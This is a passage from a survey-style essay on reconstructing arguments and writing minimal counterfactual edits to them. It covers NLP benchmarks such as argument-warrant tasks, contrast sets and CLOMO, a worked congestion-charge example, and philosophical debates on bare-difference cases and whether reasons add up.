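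Workers wrote 5,342 alternative warrants, and 1,970 items survived the later checks. The researchers measured agreement between independent groups of workers using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for which side a comment took and 0.42 for which claim a reason favoured. They did not report kappa for the warrants themselves, which some workers wrote and others checked. When 173 people tried to pick the right warrant from each pair, they averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. The best model in ArgBench did about as well as the trained group, but an item's wording can give away the answer, so Niven and Kao later added reversed versions of the items.

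Anyone reconstructing an argument also has to decide how much to spell out. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses a model to fill the gap between a premise and a claim with one, two or three unstated steps. Ryu and colleagues use a shortcut from informal logic, which makes an argument valid by adding "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This premise can always be added, but it doesn't help an editor, who can change it only by denying the whole inference. A reconstruction can also spell out too much. Before Ryu and colleagues added finer checks to their system, 48% of its reconstructions contained unnecessary premises and 44% misstated a premise, for example by turning a claim about one cold medicine into a claim about all medicines.

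### Reconstructing moral arguments

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Each model had to supply either the premises for a given conclusion or the conclusion from given premises. In most versions, the prompt also included the source passage. Another model compared the answer with a reference reconstruction.

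One of the reference arguments has three premises: false belief is bad in itself, deceiving people and breaking promises either cause false beliefs or are attempts to cause them, and it is wrong to cause something bad in itself unless something overrides this. The conclusion is that deceiving people and breaking promises are wrong even when nobody suffers as a result.

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. Their scores were about 0.08 higher on average for premises than for conclusions. Some of the lost points had little to do with reasoning. Models often split one conclusion into "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong", and could score zero because neither half matched the reference. They also tended to list three to six conclusions where the reference had one.

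When Kierans and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for, its score on premise questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Five newer models all reached 0.65 to 0.68 with the best prompt for each model, chosen after seeing the results. A single set of instructions for all five raised their average only from 0.51 to 0.58, and those instructions also included the number of premises. An editor with a new argument doesn't yet know that number, so can't give it to the model.

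Removing the source passage from conclusion questions barely lowered the models' performance and often improved it. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models had already learned these arguments in training. The models could also have worked out the conclusions from the premises, which they were still given, as a capable reader often can. Either way, the result gives little reason to think a model can extract premises from an unfamiliar text.

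It is also hard to tell what counts as a good score. No human experts have taken the test, and the judging model agreed only moderately with a human rater (kappa of about 0.52). A single model generated all the reference arguments, and human reviewers removed bad ones but did not add other readings. Ryu and colleagues point out that one argument may have several faithful reconstructions, so a model can lose points for a defensible reading.

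### Two maps of the congestion-charge argument

Habernal and colleagues' method also works on the congestion charge. If the reason that a charge would mean fewer asthma admissions is assumed to support not charging drivers, the missing assumption might be that the charge would cost people more than the fall in admissions is worth. Reversing that assumption gives the hidden warrant that the fall in admissions is worth more than the charge would cost people.

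One way to map the argument puts that warrant at the centre. In this health map, four linked premises lead to the conclusion that the city should charge drivers:

- An official trial cut traffic by a fifth.
- A permanent charge would have a similar effect (unstated).
- Less traffic means fewer asthma admissions.
- The fall in admissions is worth more than the charge would cost people (unstated).

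The buses are a convergent premise.

The fairness map keeps the four linked premises and adds an unstated objection, that the charge is unfair to poorer residents, and the buses as the reply to it. If an editor removes the buses, the conclusion loses its support, even though every health premise is still true.

The text gives some support to each map. The author lists the three stated premises side by side after "because", as people do with separate reasons, and the health map doesn't require adding an objection that isn't in the text. But the word "poorer" has no role in that map. If the buses were simply a benefit, the author could have said only that the revenue would fund buses.

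An editor who wants to change the premise that matters most will choose different places on the two maps. The health map points to the asthma premise, or to the balance between health and cost. That balance is not in the text, so the editor has to write in something it depends on, such as a charge of £5 a day in one version and £50 in the other. (This is not a clean edit, since a higher charge would also keep more cars out and hit poorer drivers harder.) The fairness map points to the bus clause. Replacing it in three ways gives these results:

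| What replaces the bus clause | Health map | Fairness map |
|---|---|---|
| The revenue will repay the city's debt | Conclusion stands | Conclusion loses its support |
| The revenue will fund buses for wealthy suburbs | Conclusion stands | Conclusion loses its support |
| Poorer residents will not have to pay | Conclusion stands | Conclusion stands |

Using the revenue to pay down debt could therefore serve as a control edit on the health map, whereas it is the main test on the fairness map. Spending it on suburban buses instead helps distinguish the two readings, because this keeps a public benefit but no longer compensates the people who can least afford the charge.

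A system like Pirozelli and colleagues' would probably return something close to the health map. It looks for attacks only among the units it has found in the text, and it adds unstated premises only to links it has already drawn. It has no step for generating objections that the author never mentions, so an editor who relied on its output could easily classify the debt edit as a control.

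## Kinds of edit and how people write them

After choosing a premise, an editor has to decide what to do with it. In the congestion-charge argument, the editor could delete the clause about buses, make it false, replace it with a clause about debt, or keep it and add a fact that undermines it. The usual methods for writing such edits draw heavily on two 2020 papers, neither of which was mainly about arguments.

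### Two methods from 2020

Both papers dealt with models that got good test scores for the wrong reasons. In one large collection of sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the pairs where it does. This pattern was an accident of how people had written the pairs. The test pairs had the same pattern, so a model could learn it in training and use it to score well on the test.

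Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, created new training data by asking crowd workers to reverse the verdicts of film reviews. Each revised review had to fit its new label and remain coherent, with no unnecessary changes. For sentence pairs, workers revised one sentence and left the other alone. In the resulting counterfactually augmented data, every original has a near-copy with a different label. If both copies mention that the film is a horror film, the word "horror" can't help a model predict the verdict, so the model has to learn from the words that the worker changed. Models trained only on the originals did badly on the revised texts, and vice versa, while models trained on both did well on both.

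Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same kind of edit for testing. They start from a single test item *x*. Its local decision boundary is the set

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

which contains every text *x′* that is closer to *x* than some small distance *ε*, along with its correct label *y′*. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is a sample from this set, usually of texts whose correct label differs from that of *x*. A model is consistent on a contrast set if its answer *ŷ* is right for every text in it:

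$$\hat{y} = y' \quad \text{for all } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

The published consistency scores also require the right answer on the original item. This makes consistency much harder to achieve by luck than accuracy. Suppose a reason supports a claim in the original and counts against it after the edit. A model that always answers "for" gets half of these items right but scores zero on consistency, because it gets one item wrong in every pair.

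The definition needs a distance measure *d* and a limit *ε*, which Gardner and colleagues leave to the judgment of experts. For each of ten datasets, researchers who knew it well, and had usually built it, wrote the edits. Gardner and colleagues advise against using crowd workers, who may not know which skill a dataset is supposed to test. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then drift towards that model's particular weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. Edits that changed a sentence's grammar, such as turning "demanded talks with local US commanders" into "demanded talks with great urgency", were the slowest, at ten to fifteen minutes each.

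One of the ten datasets contains debate claims, each with a reason for or against it. An annotator negated the claim, and two other annotators then judged which side the reason was on. For example, "Should we live in space?" became "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?" The reason, that exploration is part of what defines humanity, stayed the same but now counted against the claim. Negating a claim is about as close as a debate gets to having a formal operator, since a reason for doing something is normally a reason against giving it up. The edit tests only whether a model can identify which side a reason is on, not how much support the reason gives.

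Another dataset pairs a general rule, such as that a certain hormone makes plants grow, with a situation to apply it to. Editors could reverse the rule, so that the hormone stops growth, or keep the rule and change the situation. Such a rule works much like a warrant, so people editing arguments face the same choice, at least when someone has stated the warrant.

| Dataset | Model, original items | Model, edited items | Model, consistency | People, original and edited |
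|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate claims | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 and 90.3 |
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 and 93.9 |
| Working out who a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 and 88.4 |
| Applying a rule to a situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 and 73.0 |
| Arithmetic and ordering in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | Not tested |

Across all ten datasets, the models lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points on a 100-point scale, though the measure varies by dataset. The researchers themselves, answering items that colleagues had edited, lost much less, so the edited items were not simply harder or badly written. These models are long out of date, but comparing results on original and edited items is still a standard way to find this kind of failure. A poor result shows that a model makes mistakes on texts close to a particular item, but a good result doesn't rule such mistakes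 out, because nobody can write every possible small edit to a text.

The film reviews show how much experts' edits can vary. In one, a viewer who had been "extremely tolerant" and "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and "quite happy by the end". The editor correctly kept the remark that the film "got a bad review in the paper", since the newspaper's opinion doesn't depend on this viewer's. In another review, the editor changed "the greatest film" to "the most horrendous film" but also changed "rich" to "low budgeted", which added a claim about money that the new verdict didn't require. Three annotators spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits to 588 reviews, so even careful, time-consuming work produces off-target changes.

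### Negating the claim and swapping the warrants

Habernal and colleagues' task, in which a model picks the right warrant from a pair, had the same weakness as the sentence pairs. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT, a 2018 Google language model, got 77% right in its best run, only three points below the average for people with no training in reasoning.

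They then hid the claim and the reason, and showed BERT only the two warrants. BERT should not have been able to tell which warrant was right without seeing the rest of the argument, but it still got up to 71% right. The word "not" explained much of this result. It appeared in just one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. The crowd workers may have introduced this pattern, since inserting a "not" is often the quickest way to turn an alternative into its warrant.

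Niven and Kao removed the clue by adding a reversed copy of every item, in which the claim is negated and the warrants trade places. In paraphrase, one item looks like this:

| | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right warrant | Rival search sites do not send their users to Google | Rival search sites all send their users to Google |
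| Wrong warrant | Rival search sites all send their users to Google | Rival search sites do not send their users to Google |

Every warrant is now right once and wrong once, so no word in the warrants can predict the answer by itself. When BERT was trained on the original items and tested on both versions, its best score fell to 53% and its average was 50%, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. When the training data also included reversed items, BERT did better than chance again by using combinations of words in the claims and warrants. Paired edits remove only the clues that the pairing balances, such as single words in the warrants.

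The reversal also changes the role of the reason. People's freedom to avoid Google supports the original claim, but in the reversed version it becomes a concession: nobody has to use Google, *but since* its rivals all send their users there, its monopoly does harm. That works well enough here but badly for the item about gateway drugs, which would become "Milk isn't a gateway drug, but since milk is not marijuana, marijuana is a gateway drug." This matters little in a multiple-choice test, because the other warrant fits even worse. But an editor who asked a model the open question of whether marijuana is a gateway drug couldn't expect the reversed version to produce a yes. Niven and Kao report no human scores on the reversed items, so it is unclear how many are this weak.

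### Changing which assumption an argument needs

An editor can also keep an argument's topic and reasons but change its assumptions. For *CLOMO*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024) built 1,000 such examples from questions in the American law school admission test. A typical question presents an argument and several statements, and the test-taker picks the one the argument assumes. The annotator chose a wrong option and rewrote the argument until that option became right. Annotators could delete, add or replace words but had to keep the same division into statements. In other questions, the right option was one that would guarantee the conclusion, strengthen it or weaken it.

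In one example, a consumer advocate argues that the government "is responsible for" the higher cost of gasoline, because its policies increased demand and the demand raised prices. The argument needs this assumption:

> The government can bear responsibility for that which it indirectly causes.

The task is to make it need this one instead:

> Consumer demand for gasoline cannot increase without causing gasoline prices to increase.

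The sample answer changes "is responsible for" to "partly leads to" and adds "undoubtedly" at the end. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change from full to partial responsibility. But the word "fully" isn't in the original, and the more important change is from responsibility to causation. The advocate was blaming the government for an indirect effect, which requires a principle about who can be blamed. The new claim is only that the government helped cause the increase, so it doesn't need that principle.

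It is less clear that the edit makes the second assumption necessary. The new argument requires only that this particular rise in demand pushed up prices, not that every rise does. An editor could fix this by having the advocate conclude that any policy that increases demand will make gasoline more expensive.

These edits were small on the whole, with a median edit distance of 10 and a maximum of 66. Ten annotators wrote them and five others checked them, returning any that failed. An expert with a doctorate in logic and rhetoric then looked at 30 at random and was certain that 28 were right. To score new answers automatically, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge. Let *a* be the original argument, *a′* the edited one, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the old and new premises. If *c*(*p*, *a*) is 1 when GPT-4 decides that premise *p* plays the required role in argument *a*, and 0 otherwise, the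 score is

$$s = c(p_1, a)\,c(p_2, a') - c(p_2, a)\,c(p_2, a')$$

which is the same as

$$s = c(p_2, a')\,\big[c(p_1, a) - c(p_2, a)\big]$$

The part of the formula in brackets depends only on the original item and should always equal 1. If GPT-4 misreads the original, even a perfect edit gets 0 or −1. This may partly explain why human experts averaged only 0.58, compared with 0.475 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for the later GPT-4o. The formula also has no term for $c(p_1, a')$, so an edited argument that needs both premises gets full marks, although the instructions require that it no longer need the old one.

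Some of the failures came from editing the wrong part of the argument. One argument was that people don't need crosswords or mathematics problems to stay mentally sharp, because conversation is enough. Its evidence was a study in which people with more social contact had better mental skills. The edit had to make the argument vulnerable to the objection that the study's tests were more like mathematics than conversation. GPT-4 replaced the crosswords with sports. The new sentence was fluent and clearly different, but the edit didn't change the description of the study, which is what the objection is about. A human editor changed "social contact" to "social conversations", which at least brought the evidence closer to the objection.

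### Varying the strength of the evidence

The edits described so far change what an argument claims or assumes. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026) keeps the claims fixed and varies the quality of the evidence to study when an argument may fairly appeal to emotion. A strong appeal to fear seems reasonable if a United Nations report describes a serious danger, but less so if the source is an anonymous tweet.

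Their claims came from two places. Some were from debates in the UK parliament during 2025 about the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and about migration. Others were from Wikipedia and concerned everyday questions, such as whether to ban unsustainable logging. Each claim came with a passage of evidence, and the edits changed one of five factors in that passage. Applied to the congestion charge, the factors would give edits like these:

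| Factor | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the source | "an official trial" | "a trial by the company that makes the cameras" |
| Magnitude | "by a fifth" | "by a fiftieth" |
| Probability | "means fewer asthma admissions" | "might mean fewer asthma admissions" |
| Nearness in time | No date given | No edit |
| Nearness in space | No place given | No edit |

Four language models wrote the edits. They could change only what the passage explicitly said, so the last two rows are empty. A model first marked the shortest stretch of text it could change without breaking the grammar, and rated the factor there as low, medium or high. It then wrote a version for each of the other two levels and left the rest of the passage alone. If two or more phrases set the level together, the model had to change them all, even though that meant changing more words, because a passage with one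 high figure and one low figure would have no clear level.

Two students checked 100 of the edits. They saw the original and edited passages, with the differences highlighted, and the name of the factor that was supposed to change. They marked the factor as increased, decreased or unchanged, or marked the item as invalid, for example because something else had changed instead.

| Factor | Valid | Changed in the intended direction |
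|---|---|---|
| Probability | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Magnitude | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Nearness in time | 97.5% | 87.0% |
| Nearness in space | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Reliability of the source | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| All | 98.5% | 84.1% |

The students gave the same answer for 75 of the 100 edits, a kappa of 0.57. In 20 of the 25 disagreements, one said the factor had changed and the other said it hadn't. They disagreed about how large a change had to be to count. For example, one edit replaced the US Congress with the American Medical Association as the source. One student considered both credible, while the other looked them up and decided the medical association was somewhat more credible. Only about 3 to 5% of the edits changed the factor in the opposite direction to the one intended.

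Source reliability probably had the lowest score because it has no natural unit. Readers agree that 5% is less likely than 50%, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a charity is more reliable than a newspaper. This is a problem for minimal edits, because the smaller the change, the more likely it is that some reader won't register it. If that reader's answer then stays the same, the editor can't tell whether the factor was unimportant or the reader didn't register the change.

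Nobody rated whether the other four factors had stayed the same. Moving a disease outbreak from Manchester to Manila puts it farther from a British reader, but the reader may also think it less likely to reach them, which is a change in probability.

Chen and Eger then asked crowd workers to rate 1,176 pairs of claims and evidence, half of which used edited evidence. Many of the claims were also rewritten to make them more emotional. Five people rated each pair, and the researchers kept the three whose ratings agreed best with the rest of the group. Agreement was still weak, with rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.39. People rated an emotional appeal as justified mostly when they found it socially acceptable and its strength proportionate to the evidence. In a regression that included four criteria, the coefficients were 0.40 for acceptability, 0.30 for proportion, 0.17 for whether it was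 the right kind of emotion, and 0.10 for how far the evidence supported the claim. The last figure may be low because most of the evidence did support its claim, which left little variation to measure.

The pattern differed between emotions. Proportion to the evidence mattered most for appeals to guilt, with acceptability making almost no difference, while acceptability mattered far more than proportion for appeals to anger. An edit that weakens the evidence might therefore damage an appeal to guilt more than an appeal to anger. Stronger appeals did not generally seem less justified. When two claims came with the same evidence, the more emotional one got the lower rating in only 20.7% of 893 comparisons. Appeals also seemed partly justified without logical support, averaging 2.4 to 2.7 on a 1-to-5 scale when the evidence was neutral or opposed the claim.

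People who thought an appeal was out of proportion to its evidence could choose a reason. Appeals that they marked down for an unreliable source had the lowest average rating for proportion, 2.69, compared with 2.76 to 3.16 for the other four reasons. Chen and Eger grouped these ratings by the reasons people chose and did not compare each original passage with its edited version, so the ratings don't show whether making a source less reliable lowers the rating more than the other edits do. Someone who already found an appeal excessive may have blamed the source because that was the easiest fault to name. Comparing ratings before and after each edit would be a better test, and the dataset could support it because it pairs most claims with several passages.

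### Deleting, negating, replacing and adding

The five factors would let an editor shrink "buses" to "one bus", but not send the money somewhere else. For that, the editor has to choose among four basic operations. Here is what each might do to the end of the congestion-charge argument, after the words "asthma admissions":

| Operation | New ending | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | None | Are the other reasons enough? |
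| Negate | "although the revenue will not fund buses for poorer residents" | Does the conclusion survive if there will be no such buses? |
| Replace | "and the revenue will repay the city's debt" | Does it matter whether the money goes to buses or debt? |
| Add | "and the revenue will fund buses for poorer residents, but not for another ten years" | Does the delay undo whatever the buses contributed? |

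**Deletion** looks like the most neutral of these edits because the editor doesn't have to invent anything. It works well in logic puzzles, where only the stated premises count, but people who read an ordinary argument fill in what it leaves out. Without the bus clause, the text doesn't specify where the revenue goes, and a generous reader may assume that the city will spend it sensibly, possibly on buses. The problem is worse for common knowledge. If an editor deletes the clause about asthma, most readers will still believe that traffic fumes are bad for people's lungs and count that in favour of the charge. When the answer stays the same after a deletion, either the premise didn't matter or the reader supplied it anyway. Deletion is a better test of premises that readers couldn't guess, such as the result of the trial.

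**Negation** prevents the reader from supplying the missing premise. It usually requires a change to the connecting words, because "the city should charge drivers because the revenue will not fund buses" makes no sense. It also draws attention to what it denies. Saying that the revenue won't fund buses for poorer residents suggests that someone hoped it would, so a reader who had been thinking only about asthma may start to worry about fairness. Denying a number leaves open what happened instead. "The trial did not cut traffic by a fifth" is true if traffic fell by a sixth, fell by a half, stayed the same or went up. These have very different consequences for the argument, so the editor has to say which one is meant, and that turns the edit into a replacement.

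**Replacement** gives every reader the same definite alternative, but that alternative has merits of its own. If a reader still supports the charge when the money goes to debt, the buses may have been unimportant, or the reader may think that paying off debt is just as good. Trying several replacements can help separate these explanations. Spending the money on a fireworks display would remove the buses and add little of value, although some readers might then object to the waste. For premises that involve an amount, the editor can write a series of versions in which the trial cut traffic by a fifth, a tenth, a twentieth and a fiftieth. This shows roughly how large the cut must be to support the conclusion, which deleting the premise cannot show.

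**Addition** shows what could defeat an argument, but not whether the argument needed any particular premise, because all the original premises stay in place. An undercutting addition, such as the school holidays, tests the step from the trial to a permanent charge, while a rebutting one, such as the closed shops, tests whether the benefits outweigh a new cost. An added fact can also support the conclusion, so researchers distinguish strengthening updates from weakening ones. Adding a fact also lengthens the text, and the new fact may stand out just because it comes last or begins with "but". A suitable control is an irrelevant addition of the same length in the same position, such as "but the cameras will not be painted for another ten years".

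The same reader can respond differently to deleting a premise and to negating it. Someone who accepts the charge only if poorer residents get something in return might say yes after the deletion, assuming the council will look after them somehow, but no after the negation. An editor who tried only the deletion would conclude that the buses didn't matter to this reader. If the reader says yes to both, that is much stronger evidence that the buses didn't matter, because after the negation the reader can't assume they will be provided.

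## Whether changing one reason settles the new conclusion

Suppose a reader supports the congestion charge whether the revenue funds buses or repays debt. The use of the revenue evidently didn't determine this reader's verdict in this city. It may not follow that funding buses is no reason for a charge anywhere. Moral philosophers have argued about that kind of inference since the 1970s, because they often test a principle by comparing their verdicts on two cases that differ in one respect.

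### Smith and Jones

The best-known pair of cases comes from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975). The American Medical Association had endorsed a common view among doctors, that a doctor may sometimes stop treatment and let a patient die but may never kill one. Rachels thought many people accepted this because they believed killing is worse in itself than letting die. To test that belief, he wanted two cases that differed only in that one was a killing and the other a letting die, since any other difference might explain why people judged the cases differently.

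Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He sneaks into the bathroom while the boy is in the bath, drowns him, and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way from his own cousin's death and sneaks in with the same plan, but as he enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, and watches him drown.

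Rachels's argument, with its steps spelled out, is this:

1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If killing were worse in itself than letting die, Smith's behaviour would be worse.
4. So killing is not worse in itself than letting die.
5. So a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons.

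Rachels supports the claim that Smith is no worse by pointing out that both men had the same motive and aim. He also imagines Jones pleading that he only let the child die. If letting die were less bad than killing, this plea would have some weight, but Rachels thinks it has none.

Rachels admits that doctors' cases are nothing like this, since they involve no greed and no healthy children. But he holds that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally there either. The argument therefore works only if step 3 is true of every pair of cases, not just of the two men in the bathroom.

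### Kagan's objection

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked this step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, contrast arguments assume that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. Kagan traced this to the assumption that an act's moral status is a sum to which each factor contributes separately. If killing always took ten points off the total, Smith would lose ten and come out worse than Jones.

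Other pairs give the opposite result. Woollard describes one in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*. A mountain rescue worker is driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital for life-saving treatment. In one version, the worker sees a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. Stopping to free him would take so long that Alastair and Bryan would die, so the worker drives on. In the other version, the boulder is blocking the road, and the worker clears the way by pushing it towards Charlie. Charlie dies and the other two live in both versions, but only driving on seems permissible. Rachels's reasoning can't be sound, because it would show from this pair that killing is worse than letting die and from the bathroom pair that it isn't.

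Woollard uses an explanation from the philosopher Warren Quinn to show how the two verdicts could both be right. Defenders of the distinction claim that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but they need not claim that an unjustified killing is always worse than an unjustified letting die. Suppose, using invented numbers, that letting someone die requires a justification of strength 3, killing requires one of strength 10, and saving two lives provides 5. Saving two lives then justifies the rescue worker in driving on but not in pushing the boulder. An inheritance provides 0, so Smith and Jones both lack a sufficient justification, and comparing their cases doesn't reveal that killing requires a stronger one.

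Kagan's objection also raises the question of why factors should add up, when they might multiply or combine in some other way. Suppose that a reader scores a congestion charge like this:

$$S = r \times h + b - 4$$

Here *h* is the health benefit that the trial suggests, *r* is how far the reader trusts the trial (from 0 to 1), *b* is the value of the buses, and 4 is the cost to drivers. The reader supports the charge if *S* is above zero. Suppose the reader fully trusts an official trial and values the buses at 5, both in a smoggy city and in a seaside town where the wind already blows the fumes away.

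| Version | Smoggy city (*h* = 10) | Seaside town (*h* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original argument | 11 | 1 |
| The camera company ran the trial (*r* = 0.5) | 6 | 1 |
| The revenue will repay debt (*b* = 0) | 6 | −4 |

Trust in the trial multiplies the health benefit, so changing who ran the trial lowers the total by five points in the city but has no effect at the seaside. An editor who tried only the seaside version would conclude that the source of a trial never matters, which is the same mistake as step 3. The buses add to the total, so losing them lowers it by five points in both places. The verdict changes only at the seaside, where the charge had only slightly more support than it needed. A reason can therefore have the same weight in both places and still decide the verdict in only one of them.

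Woollard also criticizes contrast arguments on the other side. The rescue pair shows at most that people treat killing as worse than letting die, but a moral philosopher wants to know whether it *is* worse. This limitation matters less to an editor who only wants to know which reasons a particular reader relies on.

### Whether a reason keeps its weight

In the table, the buses are worth 5 wherever they run. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons generally have a fixed weight like this. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, quotes Dancy's complaint that people picture reasons as items on a kitchen scale, such as a kilogram of butter, which keep their weight whatever else is in the pan. On Dancy's view, called holism, a fact that is a reason in one context may be a stronger or weaker reason in another, no reason at all, or a reason for the other side. A promise is normally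 a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps not if someone forced you to make it.

Holists use "disabler" for a fact that cancels a reason, "amplifier" for one that strengthens it, and "attenuator" for one that weakens it. The bus clause could have all three. If the new routes go nowhere that poorer residents want to go, the promise of buses may count for nothing. The buses count for more if the charge would otherwise keep those residents from reaching the hospital, and for less if the residents can already walk there. If the buses are old diesels that will idle outside a primary school, they may even count against a policy meant to reduce asthma.

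Tucker accepts holism but argues that reasons still add up once the context has fixed their weights. In his test case, helping either Bert or Ernie alone gives a reason of weight 10, but helping both gives a total of 18 rather than 20, because each further benefit counts for a little less. Tucker holds that addition still works here because each benefit weakens the other, so each weighs 9 in the joint case, and 9 + 9 = 18.

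The arithmetic is now correct, but an editor can no longer use it alone to predict what an edit will do. If the editor removes Bert from the joint case, Ernie's benefit returns to 10. The total falls from 18 to 10, a drop of 8, although Bert's benefit weighed 9. To predict the drop, the editor has to know how the two reasons affect each other as well as what each weighs.

Adding reasons can also seem to fail when the same consideration is counted twice. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes heat more bearable. Tucker replies that neither is a basic reason. The basic reason is how miserable the run would be, which both affect. Likewise, an editor shouldn't score less traffic and fewer asthma admissions as separate benefits of the congestion charge.

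Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows how little a carefully defined additivity rules out. One example is a view associated with Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown gives the four combinations these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, so no fixed value for happiness fits both. But the totals can still be sums if the parts are different. Take four statements, each of which rules out one combination, and give them the values that Brown's formula assigns:

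- Not both virtuous and happy: −2
- Not both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- Not both vicious and unhappy: 2
- Not both vicious and happy: 4

The last three statements are true of a virtuous, happy person, and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The other three totals are also correct. The same method works for any values, so this kind of additivity does not limit what a whole case can be worth. It also does not help an editor, because nobody tests an argument by changing a statement like "not both vicious and unhappy".

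Both rescues start from verdicts about which acts are permissible and infer what the reasons must weigh. Tucker defends this as normal scientific practice. He also argues that only a limited number of features can affect a reason's weight, which would let someone who knew those features make predictions. An editor about to try an edit for the first time doesn't have those verdicts yet.

### When one reason is enough and when two are needed

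A more recent objection, from Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, is that simple addition can't handle two ordinary patterns. In some cases, two reasons are enough only when combined. For example, you are meeting a secret agent you have never seen, and you should believe that the woman in the corner is the agent only if she has both the grey trench coat and the anti-nuclear badge. In other cases, either reason is enough by itself. You should believe that your teenage son smoked marijuana at a party if he smells strongly of it or is visibly high.

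In the model that Keeling attacks, a fact adds its weight to the total if it holds and subtracts the same weight if it doesn't. One ought to act, or believe, if the total is above zero. When only one of two facts holds, the total is either

$$w_1 - w_2 \quad \text{or} \quad w_2 - w_1$$

These totals are equal and opposite, so they can't both be above zero, as the son's case requires. If a total of exactly zero also counts as enough, the son's case works with equal weights, but the agent's case fails because it requires both totals to be below zero. Each threshold can accommodate only one of the two cases, whatever the weights.

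Adding a constant to the total would help. Keeling objects that the constant would have to differ between the two patterns, and that it doesn't correspond to anything people consider when they deliberate. The second objection is less persuasive for policy arguments, where a constant can stand for the cost of the proposal. Suppose the asthma benefit and the buses each add 3 to the case for the charge, and a missing benefit adds nothing. If the cost to drivers subtracts 2, either benefit alone justifies the charge. If it subtracts 5, justifying the charge takes both benefits, so removing the buses reverses the conclusion. The argument doesn't include the cost to drivers.

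The exact question can matter just as much. In another of Keeling's examples, a witness may or may not have seen each of two defendants enter a bank. A yes requires both sightings if the court asks whether the witness saw both defendants, but only one if it asks whether the witness saw either. Similarly, changing "should charge drivers" to "may charge drivers" between tests could change how many of the reasons the conclusion needs.

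### When the pair itself distorts the verdict

All of this assumes that people's verdicts on the individual cases are correct. But Smith and Jones are both so repellent that a smaller difference between them might be hard to notice. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's comparison to wine. Two wines may be different even if you can't tell them apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice.

Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, thinks luck distorts such verdicts. Thomas Nagel described two drunk drivers who mount the same kerb in the same way. The pavement is empty when one does it, but the other hits a family. At first the second driver seems to have acted worse, but once people notice that only luck separates the two, the acts seem equal. Similarly, Jones escapes being a killer only because the boy slips. If drawing attention to luck makes any two acts seem equal,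 people would judge Smith and Jones alike whether or not killing is worse, so comparing the two can't show whether it is.

Hill prefers pairs in which luck is less prominent. In one version, Jones is about to kill his cousin with a gentle but deadly gas when he notices an unrelated leak that will kill the boy, and he lets it happen. In the other, he patches the leak and then kills the boy with his own gas. Hill judges the second act at least a bit worse.

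That pair has its own problem, since the second Jones also patches a leak and seems set on doing the killing himself. Kopeikin, a critic of Hill's earlier pairs, worries that Hill is judging the man's preference instead of his act. Hill replies that a preference for killing is worse than a preference for letting die only because killing is worse than letting die. This reply isn't decisive, because a man who will do extra work to kill a child may seem worse simply for being so determined.

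The disagreement makes it unclear whether anyone can write a pair of cases that differ in just one respect. Hill suggests a weaker requirement, that one case be a killing and the other a letting die, and that any further differences result from that one. Counterfactual edits follow the same rule. But it isn't obvious whether the killer's extra determination results from the intended difference or is a second difference.

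### More than one smallest revision

Readers of an edited argument also have to decide which of their own beliefs to give up, a problem studied in belief revision, a field of logic. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, contraction removes a belief, and revision adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. Deleting the bus clause requires at most contraction, while replacing it with debt repayment requires revision.

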